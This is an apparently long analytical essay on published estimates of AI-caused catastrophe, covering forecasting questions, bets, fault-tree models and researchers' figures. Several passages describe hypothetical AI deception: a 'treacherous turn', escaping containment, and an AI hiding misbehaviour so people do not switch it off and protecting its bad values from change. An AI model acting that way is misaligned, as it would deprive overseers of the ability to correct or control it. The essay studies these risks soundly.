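In October 2018, Tamay Besiroglu, another user, began a set of questions that separated AI from other causes. He called it the Ragnarök series, after the end of the world in Norse myth. *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* within five years or less is the first question, and a fall of that size is what the series counts as a catastrophe. Two days later the site opened a question on whether an "artificial intelligence failure-mode" would be the cause, if a catastrophe occurred. A third question, from January 2019, is about whether an AI catastrophe would reduce the population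 by 95% or more, which Besiroglu calls near extinction. Multiplying the answers gives an unconditional estimate:

P(near extinction from AI) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause | catastrophe) × P(at least 95% die | AI catastrophe)

Besiroglu (2019) summarised the forecasts in *Ragnarök series*, published on 15 October 2019. The table shows the forecasts from his later post, *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, as they stood in February 2021. That was eleven months after *The Precipice* appeared, and users could revise their answers at any time, so these figures are only a rough guide to opinion before March 2020. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

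| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Near extinction by 2100 | Near extinction, given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4.18% | 0.29% | 7% |
| Biotechnology or engineered pathogens | 4.18% | 0.17% | 4% |
| AI failure modes | 3.99% | 1.88% | 47% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 1.71% | 0.02% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology failure modes | 0.57% | not given | – |

AI accounts for 27% of the sum of the catastrophe figures, a little less than nuclear war or biotechnology, but for about 80% of the sum for near extinction. The direct question about AI's share had a Community Prediction of 25% in June 2026, close to the 27% above. The forecasters thought that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would have almost an even chance of killing nearly everyone. The Oxford participants seem to have held a similar view in 2008.

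Neither column measures existential catastrophe. A disaster that killed a tenth of the population might leave humanity's long-term future intact, and even one that killed 95% would leave hundreds of millions of people who might rebuild. The series also leaves out any future in which machines take permanent control without killing many people.

The aggregation method made a large difference. The table uses Metaculus Predictions, and if the risks are independent, its catastrophe figures imply about a 14% chance of at least one catastrophe. A commenter on the same post pointed out that the Community Prediction for a catastrophe of any kind was 24%. According to a reply, the Metaculus Prediction for that question was between these two figures.

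### Scoring a forecast of extinction

A good scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. One example is the logarithmic rule. A forecaster who enters a probability q receives ln(q) points if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. If the forecaster really believes the probability is p, the expected score is:

p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

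This is highest when q equals p, so forecasters do best by entering the probability they believe. But nobody would be left to receive the points after human extinction, so the first term is worth nothing to the forecaster. The remaining term, (1 − p) × ln(1 − q), is highest when q is zero, whatever p is. Someone who thought extinction had a 40% chance would still get the most points by entering the lowest number the site accepts.

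A Metaculus user recommended this strategy in a comment he labelled "pseudo humorous". Linch, a forecaster, quoted the comment under Besiroglu's post and thought that some users took such advice seriously or were careless about long-range questions for other reasons. Another reader replied that the supposed reward was too remote to tempt anyone. He put the chance that Metaculus would still exist in 2100 at 6%, the chance that a given user would be alive at 1%, and the chance that this user would still care about the points at 15%. These multiply to about one in 10,000, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh the gain from a dishonest forecast.

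The reply is persuasive about deliberate cheating, but by the same arithmetic, a user who spent a week studying the question could expect no more benefit than one who guessed. Users also cannot learn from their mistakes, because they will never see a series of extinction questions resolve. Beard, Rowe and Fox make a similar point about the whole field in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020), quoting the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions cannot be tested by experiment, "at least not more than once".

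Forecasters' track records are a less reliable guide here than on ordinary questions. In a later essay, *A Global Catastrophe This Century*, Besiroglu concedes there is little evidence that skill at forecasting events months or a few years away carries over to events decades away. He also suspects that people who worry about global catastrophes are more likely to answer and update these questions, which would tend to raise the estimates. The scoring problem would lower them, and nobody has measured either effect.

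The problem mostly affects forecasts of extinction. If AI killed a tenth of humanity, most forecasters would survive, and anyone who had given that event a low probability would lose points. The catastrophe column is therefore less exposed to this distortion than the near-extinction column or the 1% median.

### Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet

A bet can avoid the problem if the person who expects doom gets the money first. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for consumer prices, unless "nonaligned AI" ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan (2017) published the terms, which Yudkowsky had written.

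The terms define the end of the world narrowly. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so he would win even if machines had taken permanent control but left some people alive. He also wins if a person who controls an AI deliberately uses it to end the world. The bet is therefore roughly about whether unaligned AI will cause human extinction within thirteen years, and it does not assume that advanced AI will exist.

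At first sight the stakes imply a probability of 50%. If Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at p, he receives $100 for certain and expects to repay (1 − p) × $200, which also comes to $100 when p is one half. But $100 in 2017 was worth more to him than $100 in 2030, because he could invest it or avoid borrowing. With a real interest rate r (interest above inflation), he breaks even when:

100 × (1 + r)¹³ = (1 − p) × 200

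| Real interest rate | Value of $100 after 13 years | Chance of doom at which Yudkowsky breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 4% | $167 | 17% |
| 5.5% | $201 | about 0% |

Yudkowsky expects to gain on average if he thinks doom is more likely than the figure in the last column, and Caplan expects to gain if he thinks it is less likely. At a 2% rate, both would expect to gain if Yudkowsky put the chance at 40% and Caplan put it at almost nothing. But if Yudkowsky would otherwise have had to borrow at 5.5% above inflation, he could accept the same terms without expecting doom at all. The bet therefore does not reveal a single probability for him.

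Caplan himself called the deal "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". He thought rates that high were very unlikely, though still far more likely than Yudkowsky's scenario. The economist Scott Sumner said that, apart from the publicity, the bet was just a loan.

A lender also risks not being repaid. If both men thought there was a 10% chance that Yudkowsky or his heirs would fail to pay in a surviving world, the break-even chance of doom at 2% real interest would fall from 35% to 28%.

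Yudkowsky's explanation makes the bet an even poorer guide to his beliefs. In a comment under Caplan's post, he wrote that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency, while Caplan kept winning. Yudkowsky had joked to himself about using Caplan's luck to save the world, so he warned that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". But he added that surviving to 2030 had intuitively seemed the most he could reasonably ask for. That remark suggests serious worry about the near future, but it doesn't include a probability.

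Another commenter described an older bet. He said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survived. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if he gives a 1% chance to both happening. He could have taken the bet because he thought such an AI would almost certainly destroy the world, or because he thought nobody was likely to build one while the bet could still be collected. The bet therefore also doesn't show how likely he thought the world was to survive such an AI.

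Interest matters so much mainly because the 2017 bet is so long. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan describes a second bet that ends on the same date, less than four years away. He paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn promised to pay him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives. Over four years, the break-even chance of doom is about 46% at 2% real interest and still about 38% at 5.5%.

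## Reports and formal risk models

In February 2015, the Global Challenges Foundation published a comparison of AI with eleven other dangers. It gave most of the others a single figure but gave AI a range of 0 to 10%. Over the next two years, the careers charity 80,000 Hours published its own range, and a small group of risk analysts tried to calculate the probability of catastrophe from the steps that would lead to it.

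### Infinite impact

Dennis Pamlin, who managed the project for the foundation, and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote *12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation* (2015). They call an impact "infinite" if all human life ends, or if civilisation collapses into a state of great suffering and never recovers. "Infinite" here means that the loss is irreversible. The definition is close to that of existential catastrophe, but it does not clearly cover a future in which people live comfortably under the permanent control of machines.

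Pamlin and Armstrong also define an "infinite threshold", a lesser disaster that could bring down civilisation and so lead to an infinite impact later. Their remarks on pandemics and ecological collapse suggest that this means a disaster that kills or harms at least two billion people. The table shows their estimates for the next 100 years, or 200 years for climate change.

| Risk | Reaches the infinite threshold | Infinite impact |
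|---|---|---|
| Extreme climate change | 5% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | not available |
| Global system collapse | not available | not available |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% |
| Super-volcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% |
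| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% |
| Bad global governance | not available | not available |

The range for AI is too wide to show where AI ranks among the risks in the table. Readers who notice only the top of the range, 10%, will put AI first, since that is 2,000 times the figure for nuclear war. The eight single figures for infinite impact add up to about 0.14%, so even a true probability of 0.2% would make AI more dangerous than those eight risks combined. A true probability of zero would make it the least dangerous item in the table.

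For the other risks, Pamlin and Armstrong thought that humanity would nearly always recover. Their figures imply that a nuclear war or its aftermath would lead to an infinite impact in about one in a thousand of the cases that reached the threshold. For AI, they give the same probability for reaching the threshold as for an infinite impact. They explain that most experts expect an AI powerful enough to cause the first to be powerful enough to cause the second. In his chapter on the individual risks, Armstrong also argues that an AI would turn on people only if it expected to win, and that one able to engineer the collapse of civilisation could also hunt down the survivors. In the 2008 Oxford survey, the median estimate for a billion deaths from AI had also been the same as for extinction.

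Each column probably contains a range because there was so little to work from. Pamlin and Armstrong call AI the risk about which least is known, since nobody could describe a working AI of this kind in detail or the sequence of events that would lead from 2015 to disaster. The only existing estimates came from a small group that included "a significant proportion of people with a passion for AI". A single figure for AI would have looked as solid as the one for asteroids, for which astronomers had good data and tested calculations.

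Pamlin and Armstrong do not say how likely the true value is to fall within the range, so it is not a confidence interval. It is also not Armstrong's personal estimate, which he gave elsewhere. He wrote the chapter describing the twelve risks, and Pamlin wrote and edited the rest, including the chapter on probabilities.

Pamlin and Armstrong chose a 100-year horizon partly because small annual risks add up. Insurers often hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 1 in 200 years, and Pamlin and Armstrong point out that this rule would exclude many of the risks in their report. Even a 10% risk over a century, if spread evenly, comes to only about 1 in 950 a year, so an insurer following the rule could ignore it every year.

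### 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good through their careers. In its 2017 profile of AI as a global problem, it put the risk of a serious catastrophe caused by machine intelligence within the next 100 years at between 1 and 10%. This unconditional estimate was the organisation's own judgement, not the result of a survey or a formal model. "Serious catastrophe" is a looser term than extinction or infinite impact.

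The phrase "something like 10%" comes from a later revision of the profile. Dating it to 2017 treats the top of the original range as a central estimate. It also hides the fact that, by the time of the revision, the organisation had become more worried, or at least more willing to name the higher number.

80,000 Hours also estimated in 2017 that the risk of human extinction in the next century, from all causes, was 3% or more. This is compatible with a risk of up to 10% of a serious catastrophe from AI alone, because 3% was a minimum and a serious catastrophe need not kill everyone. For example, if AI had a 6% chance of causing a serious catastrophe, and a third of such catastrophes ended in extinction, the risk of extinction from AI would be 2%. Engineered pandemics, nuclear war and all other causes would then account for at least one more percentage point.

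### A fault tree for superintelligence

Pamlin and Armstrong described their figures as placeholders and listed fault trees among the methods that could improve them. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who had helped with their methodology, and his colleague Anthony Barrett built a fault tree for AI. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) set out its structure and appeared in a journal in 2017.

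A fault tree starts with the failure that the analyst wants to prevent and works backwards to its possible causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur to produce the failure, and an OR gate joins causes that can each produce it alone. Analysts had already used the method to study risks such as nuclear war and accidents at nuclear power plants.

Barrett and Baum define failure as a global catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than people in all respects. In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. It produces a series of ever more intelligent AIs, and the last gains enough advantage to dominate the world. The scenario ends in catastrophe only if six conditions all hold.

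| | Condition | What would prevent the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence | It is physically impossible or beyond human ability |
| P₂ | People create a seed AI | Nobody builds one |
| P₃ | Containment fails | Isolation, limits on self-improvement or other AIs hold it back |
| P₄ | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | The designers succeed |
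| P₅ | The AI does not make its own goals safe | It develops cooperative values by itself |
| P₆ | Nothing deters it from acting unsafely | Another agent makes an attack too costly |

Since AND gates join the six conditions, the probability of catastrophe is their product:

P = P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄ × P₅ × P₆

Each factor must be the probability of its condition given that the earlier ones hold. Multiplying six factors turns moderate differences of opinion into large ones. A person who puts every factor at 0.9 gets a 53% chance of catastrophe, while one who puts every factor at 0.7 gets 12%.

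The probability at an OR gate is one minus the chance that none of the causes occurs. For two independent causes with probabilities a and b, this is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Barrett and Baum's account of containment shows how easy it is to choose the wrong gate, which can matter more than choosing the wrong number. They write that containment fails if either the limits on self-improvement or the measures for holding a finished superintelligence fail. They then restate this as the AI taking off and nothing holding it afterwards, which requires both to fail. If each safeguard has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails is 75% under the first version and 25% under the second. The second makes more sense because either safeguard would be enough if it worked.

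Elsewhere in the tree, Barrett and Baum deliberately leave a gate's type undecided and label it "AND/OR?". They list four kinds of safety measure that designers could build into a seed AI, such as safe goals and goals that stay the same as the AI improves itself. Researchers did not know whether one of these would be enough or whether an AI would need them all. If each has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that the whole effort fails is 6% if one is enough and 94% if all four are needed.

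Barrett and Baum gave no probability for any of the six conditions. They considered many of the conditions highly uncertain and left the research needed to quantify them for later. They also assumed, without endorsing the view, that people losing control of their future to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. Any probability calculated from this tree would therefore leave out some futures that count as existential catastrophes. It would also leave out disasters caused by AI that does not improve itself, such as a war fought with AI weapons.

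### Bostrom and Goertzel in numbers

Baum, Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, published the first figures for the tree in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (2017). They took a published disagreement between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had criticised *Superintelligence*, and matched its main points to three of the six conditions.

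Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about whether people would notice that an AI had bad values while they could still stop it, which bears on containment (P₃). Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and attacks once it is strong. Goertzel thinks an AI would struggle to keep deceiving people who were still cleverer than it was. In his view, it would probably misbehave before it had learned either that people objected or how to hide its misbehavior. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble".

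On P₄, Bostrom argues that human values are so complex that designers may fail to instil them even if they try hard. Goertzel accepts that these values are harder to learn than most concepts, but sees no extraordinary obstacle for systems that are getting better at learning complex things. The argument over P₅ is about what an AI would do with bad values. Bostrom expects it to protect them, since it is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future self still shares them. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same values, though he concedes that these could allow much that people today would find abhorrent.

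Baum and colleagues then gave each position a probability and a weight based on how plausible they found the position. The two weights for each condition add up to one, and the last column is the weighted average of the two probabilities.

| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₃: containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
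| P₄: people fail to make its goals safe | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| P₅: it does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.905 |

They set the other three conditions to 1, so the result is:

P = 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905 ≈ 0.25

Using only Bostrom's positions gives a probability of 0.51, and using only Goertzel's gives 0.10. Equal weights give 0.26, which is close to the result from the paper's own weights only because those weights strongly favor Goertzel on two conditions and Bostrom on the third.

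The 25% estimate is conditional and has no time horizon. It assumes that superintelligence is possible, that someone creates a seed AI and that nothing deters the result. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that they had no justification for setting the probabilities of these conditions to 1, and that the creation of a seed AI is far from guaranteed. If the probability of someone creating a seed AI were 20%, the unconditional estimate would fall to 5%.

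Baum and colleagues chose the numbers after reading what Bostrom and Goertzel had written, so neither the 51% for Bostrom nor the 10% for Goertzel is the man's own estimate. They aimed to be faithful to the two men's thinking. Goertzel commented on a draft, but Bostrom does not appear in the acknowledgements. Neither man's arguments lead to a specific number. For example, someone could accept everything Bostrom wrote about the treacherous turn and still put the probability that containment fails at 0.3 or 0.95.

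Baum and colleagues say they meant the numbers "mainly for illustration and discussion purposes". They put little effort into them, had low confidence in them and thought some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Positions other than Bostrom's and Goertzel's could move the answer to almost anywhere between 0 and 1. They thought 25% was probably too high. Listing that figure beside the survey results as an expert estimate is therefore a mistake.

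In one passage, Baum and colleagues rely too heavily on the numbers. They write that 10% for Goertzel and 51% for Bostrom are both extremely high, so the two "would seem to agree" that superintelligence is a major risk. But Goertzel's 10% is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, three numbers that Baum and colleagues picked themselves, and they gave every other condition a probability of 1. Had they picked 0.1 for each of the three, the result would have been 0.1%, and the apparent agreement would have disappeared.

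### What the calculation adds

An engineer building a fault tree for a power station can look up how often pumps and valves have failed. Nobody has such records for superintelligence, so the tree adds no evidence to the judgements that go into it. Errors in those judgements also multiply, so if each of the three numbers behind the 25% were twice as high as it should be, the result would be eight times too high.

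How the analyst divides up the problem can also bias the answer. People who must list many conditions that all have to hold may give each a modest probability and so get a very small product. An OR gate has the opposite effect, because each extra route to disaster adds to the total. Sandberg and Bostrom warned about this unpacking bias in 2008. A detailed tree is not necessarily more accurate than a single guess, although Baum and colleagues argue that estimates from detailed models are generally more reliable.

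Simple multiplication goes wrong if the conditions share a cause and the analyst overlooks it. Suppose that half of all possible developers are careful, with a 20% chance of failing at containment and a 20% chance of failing at safe goals, while the other half are careless and have an 80% chance of failing at each. The average chance of each failure is 50%, which suggests a 25% chance of both. The correct answer is 34%, since the two failures tend to happen to the same developers:

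0.5 × (0.2 × 0.2) + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.34

The weights on Bostrom and Goertzel raise the same problem. With equal weights, Baum and colleagues get 26% by averaging the two positions separately for each condition. But a reader who thinks that one of the two men is right about everything, and that each is equally likely to be the one, should average the final answers, 51% and 10%, which gives 31%.

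The tree is more useful for finding out which disagreements matter. Bostrom's result is about five times Goertzel's. This ratio is the product of three factors: 1.2 from containment, 2.25 from human attempts to make the AI's goals safe, and 1.9 from the AI's own goals. On these inputs, settling the argument about the treacherous turn would change the estimated risk by at most a fifth, while settling the argument about human values could more than double or halve it. A reader who finds this implausible can see which input to dispute. Baum and colleagues kept the gap on containment small because they thought spotting bad values was only one part of containing an AI.

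The same structure helps with decisions, even if nobody trusts the total. Baum and colleagues apply it to confinement, which means cutting an AI off from the outside world. Bostrom favoured strict isolation and suggested a single international project whose scientists could communicate with the world only through one vetted channel. Goertzel thought an AI would be safer if it interacted with many people as it developed. Isolation should make containment less likely to fail, but it could leave the AI with fewer chances to learn human values.

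Baum and colleagues did not estimate the size of either effect, but their inputs illustrate the trade-off. If isolation cut the chance of containment failing by a fifth, from 0.51 to 0.41, a rise of a quarter in the chance of unsafe goals, from 0.55 to 0.69, would cancel the benefit. If isolation halved the chance of containment failing, it would reduce the overall risk even if it made unsafe goals certain. Neither result depends on how likely anyone is to build a seed AI, because that probability multiplies the risk equally with or without isolation.

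But a government or charity would also need the total to decide how much money to spend on such measures. Nearly a decade later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still describes analyses of catastrophic AI risk as hard to use directly for setting risk thresholds or choosing between policies.

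## Figures given by individuals before The Precipice

Between 2017 and January 2020, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a probability of AI catastrophe. Elon Musk, the philosopher William MacAskill and two other AI safety researchers gave different kinds of figures in the same period, which readers could mistake for such a probability.

| Person | Date | Figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
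| Elon Musk | reported November 2017 | 5–10% | Chance of "success", apparently in making AI safe |
| Rohin Shah | 6 August 2019 | about 10% | Chance that AI with goals of its own causes human extinction, if people focused on the long term do no more about it |
| Paul Christiano | 13 August 2019 | about 10% | Share of the future's expected value lost through failure to align AI |
| Adam Gleave | 27 August 2019 | about 10% | Chance that the safety problem is close to unsolvable |
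| William MacAskill | January 2020 | 1% | Chance of existential catastrophe from any cause this century |

### Musk's remark to Neuralink

Musk gave his figure to employees of Neuralink, his company developing links between brains and computers, after showing them a documentary about AI. The Independent, which took the quotation from Rolling Stone, quotes him as saying, "Maybe there's a five to 10 percent chance of success [of making AI safe]". The square brackets indicate that a journalist added those words to explain what Musk meant by success.

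Other outlets took the remark to mean that AI would probably kill everyone, including SiliconANGLE in *Elon Musk warns there's only a small chance artificial intelligence won't kill* (2017) and The Next Web in *Elon Musk basically confirms AI is coming to eradicate the human race* (2017). A 5 to 10% chance of making AI safe implies a 90 to 95% chance of failing to, but unsafe AI would not necessarily kill anyone. Musk also worried that a few companies would control extremely powerful AI, and he named Facebook, Google and Amazon. If he counted that as failure, his 90 to 95% includes outcomes in which everyone survives.

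The press reports give no time horizon and no reasons for the number. Musk was also explaining to employees why the company's product was needed, which gave him a motive to make the danger sound large. In 2024, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20%, according to *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). The 2017 and 2024 figures probably refer to different events, because reading the 2017 remark as a 90% chance of doom would mean that Musk had become far more hopeful by 2024.

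### A search for optimists

The three figures from August 2019 come from interviews for which AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, sought out optimists. In *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, Bergal (2019) describes the interview with Christiano as part of an "AI optimism project". She also told Gleave that the group had been talking to people more optimistic about AI than many others in the community.

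A fourth interview, in September, was with the economist Robin Hanson. Shah summarised all four in his newsletter and found that the interviewees (himself included) were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk and thought sudden jumps in AI's abilities fairly unlikely. They also expected the wider AI community to work on the problem as evidence of it grew. Their numbers represent the views of the field's more hopeful members rather than the average view among safety researchers.

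### Christiano's expected loss

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on AI alignment, which he understood as getting an AI to try to do what people want. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, the interviewers wanted to know whether work on reducing AI risk was worth the effort, and he volunteered that alignment is "like 10% doominess". When asked what that meant, he explained that failure to align AI makes the future 10% worse in expectation.

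Christiano needed the number for a rough cost-benefit calculation. If good preparation could cut the loss of the future's expected value from 10% to 5%, and one extra researcher could achieve a thousandth of that improvement, the researcher would save one part in 20,000 of that value. He thought this was a good deal.

An expected loss combines how likely a failure is with how much it would cost:

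expected loss = P(failure) × average share of the future's value lost if failure happens

Very different beliefs can therefore produce the same 10%, as these invented cases show.

| Chance of failure | What failure means | Share of value lost | Expected loss | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Everyone dies | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | People survive but lose control of half the future's resources | 50% | 10% | 0% |
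| 100% | The future goes slightly worse than it could have | 10% | 10% | 0% |

If the expected loss is 10% of the future's value, the chance of extinction from this cause is at most 10%, assuming that extinction destroys all of that value and no failure makes the future better. The probability of existential catastrophe could be as high as 20% if losing half of the future's value is enough to count.

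Christiano thought that even an unaligned AI would probably be "not that bad", although he gave this little weight. His probability that people would fail to align AI must then have been somewhat above 10%. He gave a similar answer two years later, which shows that he was speaking carefully in 2019. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, he said he often thinks in terms of the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost, and guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20% worse.

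Christiano's 10% covers only cases where people try to build an AI that does what they want, but the AI turns out not to be trying to do it. It excludes deliberate misuse. It also excludes cases where an aligned AI later builds an unaligned one, which he regarded as the first AI's problem to solve. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, tended to include those cases, which is one reason their estimates were higher than his.

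Christiano started from a prior, the probability that seems sensible before looking at the detailed arguments. He reasoned that people who build an AI will presumably try to make it do what they want, and that few problems can be bad enough to destroy a tenth of the future's value. He considered the example of a hundred such problems, which would leave 0.9¹⁰⁰ of that value, or about one part in 38,000.

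This calculation is weaker than it looks. The future could not be worth much if there were a hundred problems of that size, but ten would still leave 35% of its value. The calculation also does not identify which problems are that large. Building machines that may become more capable than people is an obvious candidate, so a low prior for a problem picked at random is weak evidence about this one.

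Christiano's argument relies mostly on what he called "saving throws", after the dice rolls that let a player in a role-playing game escape harm. There may be no real problem. If there is one, researchers may solve it on paper in advance, or deal with difficulties by trial and error as they come up. If neither works, people may decline to build an AI that would destroy everything they value. The world ends up with a dangerous unaligned AI only if every saving throw fails.

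He put rough numbers on two of them: odds of two to one that a non-trivial problem exists, and at least a one-in-three chance of solving it completely on paper. If the second number applies to worlds where the problem is real, the chance of getting past both safeguards is at most:

2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 ≈ 44%

The remaining safeguards would together have to prevent more than three quarters of the failures to bring 44% down to 10%. Christiano did not do this calculation, and he warned that his numbers were "very made up" and would all be different if the interviewers asked again. The calculation still shows how much he was relying on trial and error and on people's restraint.

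The strongest objection is that carelessness could defeat several of these safeguards at once, the same problem of shared causes that affects fault trees. Christiano acknowledged this, but thought that partial successes in several areas could also add up to reduce the risk. For example, a partial theory makes trial and error easier, and clear evidence of danger makes restraint more likely. Neither he nor his critics could measure which effect is larger, and with this many safeguards the answer could easily change the estimate by a factor of two or three.

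MIRI's researchers and Christiano also disagreed about how hard the problem was. Christiano was encouraged by the history of algorithms, where problems that are not provably impossible are usually solved within a hundred years, and many within ten. But a solution that takes fifty years would come too late if AI arrives in twenty, and he conceded that messy problems fit the pattern less well than clean ones. He also did not accept MIRI's analogy with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and produced creatures with other goals. He thought people could probably breed a docile animal slightly smarter than themselves. MIRI replied that docility would not survive a radical increase in intelligence. Christiano answered that it did not need to, because each generation of AI could help make the next one safe.

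Evidence could eventually settle this last disagreement, which is about how AI will develop. Until then, small changes in a figure like Christiano's mean very little. He said that his views varied from day to day more through inconsistency than through any real change of mind.

### Shah's 90% chance of safety

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Bergal asked Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, how likely things were to go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". Shah first said 80 to 90%, then settled on 90%, while protesting that nobody can predict the future.

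The remaining 10% covers fewer outcomes than the question did. At Shah's request, AI Impacts noted in the transcript that he was considering only AI systems that pursue goals other than humanity's, and AI Impacts' summary describes the event as human extinction. His figure therefore excludes cases such as an AI that faithfully serves a dictator. It also assumes that the AI safety field has vanished, but that its existing work survives and other conscientious AI researchers carry on. The estimate does not specify a time period.

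Shah doubted that his estimate was precise. In the discussion under *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, he wrote that on another day he might have said 80% or 95%, but probably not 70% or 99%. He gave his 5% figure in the same discussion, in an exchange about *The Precipice* after Ord's book was out. He supposed that longtermists, people who give great weight to humanity's long-term future, could halve the risk from one in ten to one in twenty. He called this second number even more made up than the first.

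Shah was optimistic mainly because he expected AI to improve gradually. Systems would then have failures short of extinction before any could fail catastrophically, and researchers would learn from those failures and fix the underlying fault. As an example, he cited the large amount of research on fairness that followed once people noticed that AI systems were treating some groups unfairly. He also thought developers would have a selfish reason to be careful, because extinction would kill them too.

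He thought an AI could cause extinction only by deceiving people, since they would otherwise switch it off. Like Goertzel, he expected people to catch such deception before it became fatal.

He gave his other reasons less weight. He expected more capable systems to be easier to understand, because they would rely on concepts that people also use, such as objects, causes and deception. He also doubted that an AI would consist of a powerful intelligence with a separate goal plugged into it, as many arguments for catastrophe assume. He thought current systems were more like bundles of habits that training had rewarded. In his view this weakened the case for expecting disaster, though he accepted that it did not make the systems safe.

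If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, Shah put the chance of doom at 70% or perhaps more. He trusted this figure even less than his others, because he found such a world hard to imagine. Taken together with his overall 10%, it limits how likely he could have thought a sudden jump was. If q is the probability of a sudden jump and g is the risk when progress is gradual, then:

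0.7 × q + g × (1 − q) = 0.1

| Chance of a sudden jump (q) | Risk if progress is gradual (g) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 14% | 0.2% |

Shah could not consistently have given a sudden jump a probability much above 14%. Someone who agreed with him on everything in the second row but gave a sudden jump a 50% chance would get an overall risk of about 38%. This one question could therefore explain most of the difference between Shah's estimate and those of his more worried colleagues. But he may not have combined his numbers so carefully, because he raised his estimate in 2020 after reconsidering sudden progress.

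Daniel Filan, who also worked at the Berkeley centre, made the most serious objection to the argument from gradual progress. He agreed that people would notice deception early, but thought they could wrongly believe they had fixed it. Only one person in charge of a large team would need to make that mistake and release the system. Shah replied that such a person would answer to shareholders, governments and the public, and that people are generally cautious about large dangers, but he did not claim that this ruled out Filan's scenario.

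Filan's objection is strong because the risk builds up with each release. If each of twenty releases of dangerous systems had a 0.5% chance of this mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. To keep the total near 10%, developers would have to be right about their repairs 199 times in 200. They may be that reliable, as engineers in some industries are, but general human caution is not enough to show that they would be.

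Filan also effectively criticized the argument from interpretability. Even a harmless AI will probably have a concept of deception, because the concept is useful for understanding people, so finding it inside a system does not show whether the system plans to deceive anyone. Shah agreed, and said he had meant only that the work might be easier than people expected.

Another commenter questioned whether developers' self-interest would protect everyone else, because most of the people whom extinction would harm live in other countries or have not been born. Each developer would therefore bear only a small part of the harm and take more risk than it should. Shah agreed and said this was why he worked on alignment. But he thought a properly altruistic world would accept only a risk well below 1%, and his 10% estimate was already far above that.

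In *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, Bergal (2019) called Shah's estimate of a 90% chance of safety "unusually large". One reader objected that she had given no evidence for this, and that a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to bring someone into the field. The reader also feared that people would raise their own estimates of the risk just because they heard that respected researchers were more pessimistic. Too few figures had been published to tell whether Shah was an outlier.

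### Gleave's two sets of numbers

Adam Gleave, another doctoral student at the Berkeley centre, gave separate probabilities for how hard the safety problem would turn out to be. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), he gave about 10% to a version of the problem he associated with MIRI, in which anything not designed from mathematical principles is unsafe and there is probably nothing anyone can do. He gave 20 to 30% to researchers solving the problem by default unless they are "completely careless", and the remaining 60 to 70% to cases where safety work might make a difference.

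None of these figures is a probability of catastrophe. If the hard version leads to disaster and the easy one does not, the probability of catastrophe could range from 10%, if all of the middle cases end well, to 80%, if none of them do.

Later in the interview, Bergal asked Gleave how likely advanced AI was to pose "a significant risk of harm" if there were no separate AI safety movement. Gleave said 60 to 70%, assuming someone builds advanced AI. He thought the movement would lower this to 30 to 40% if it kept growing at its current pace, and to 10 to 20% at best.

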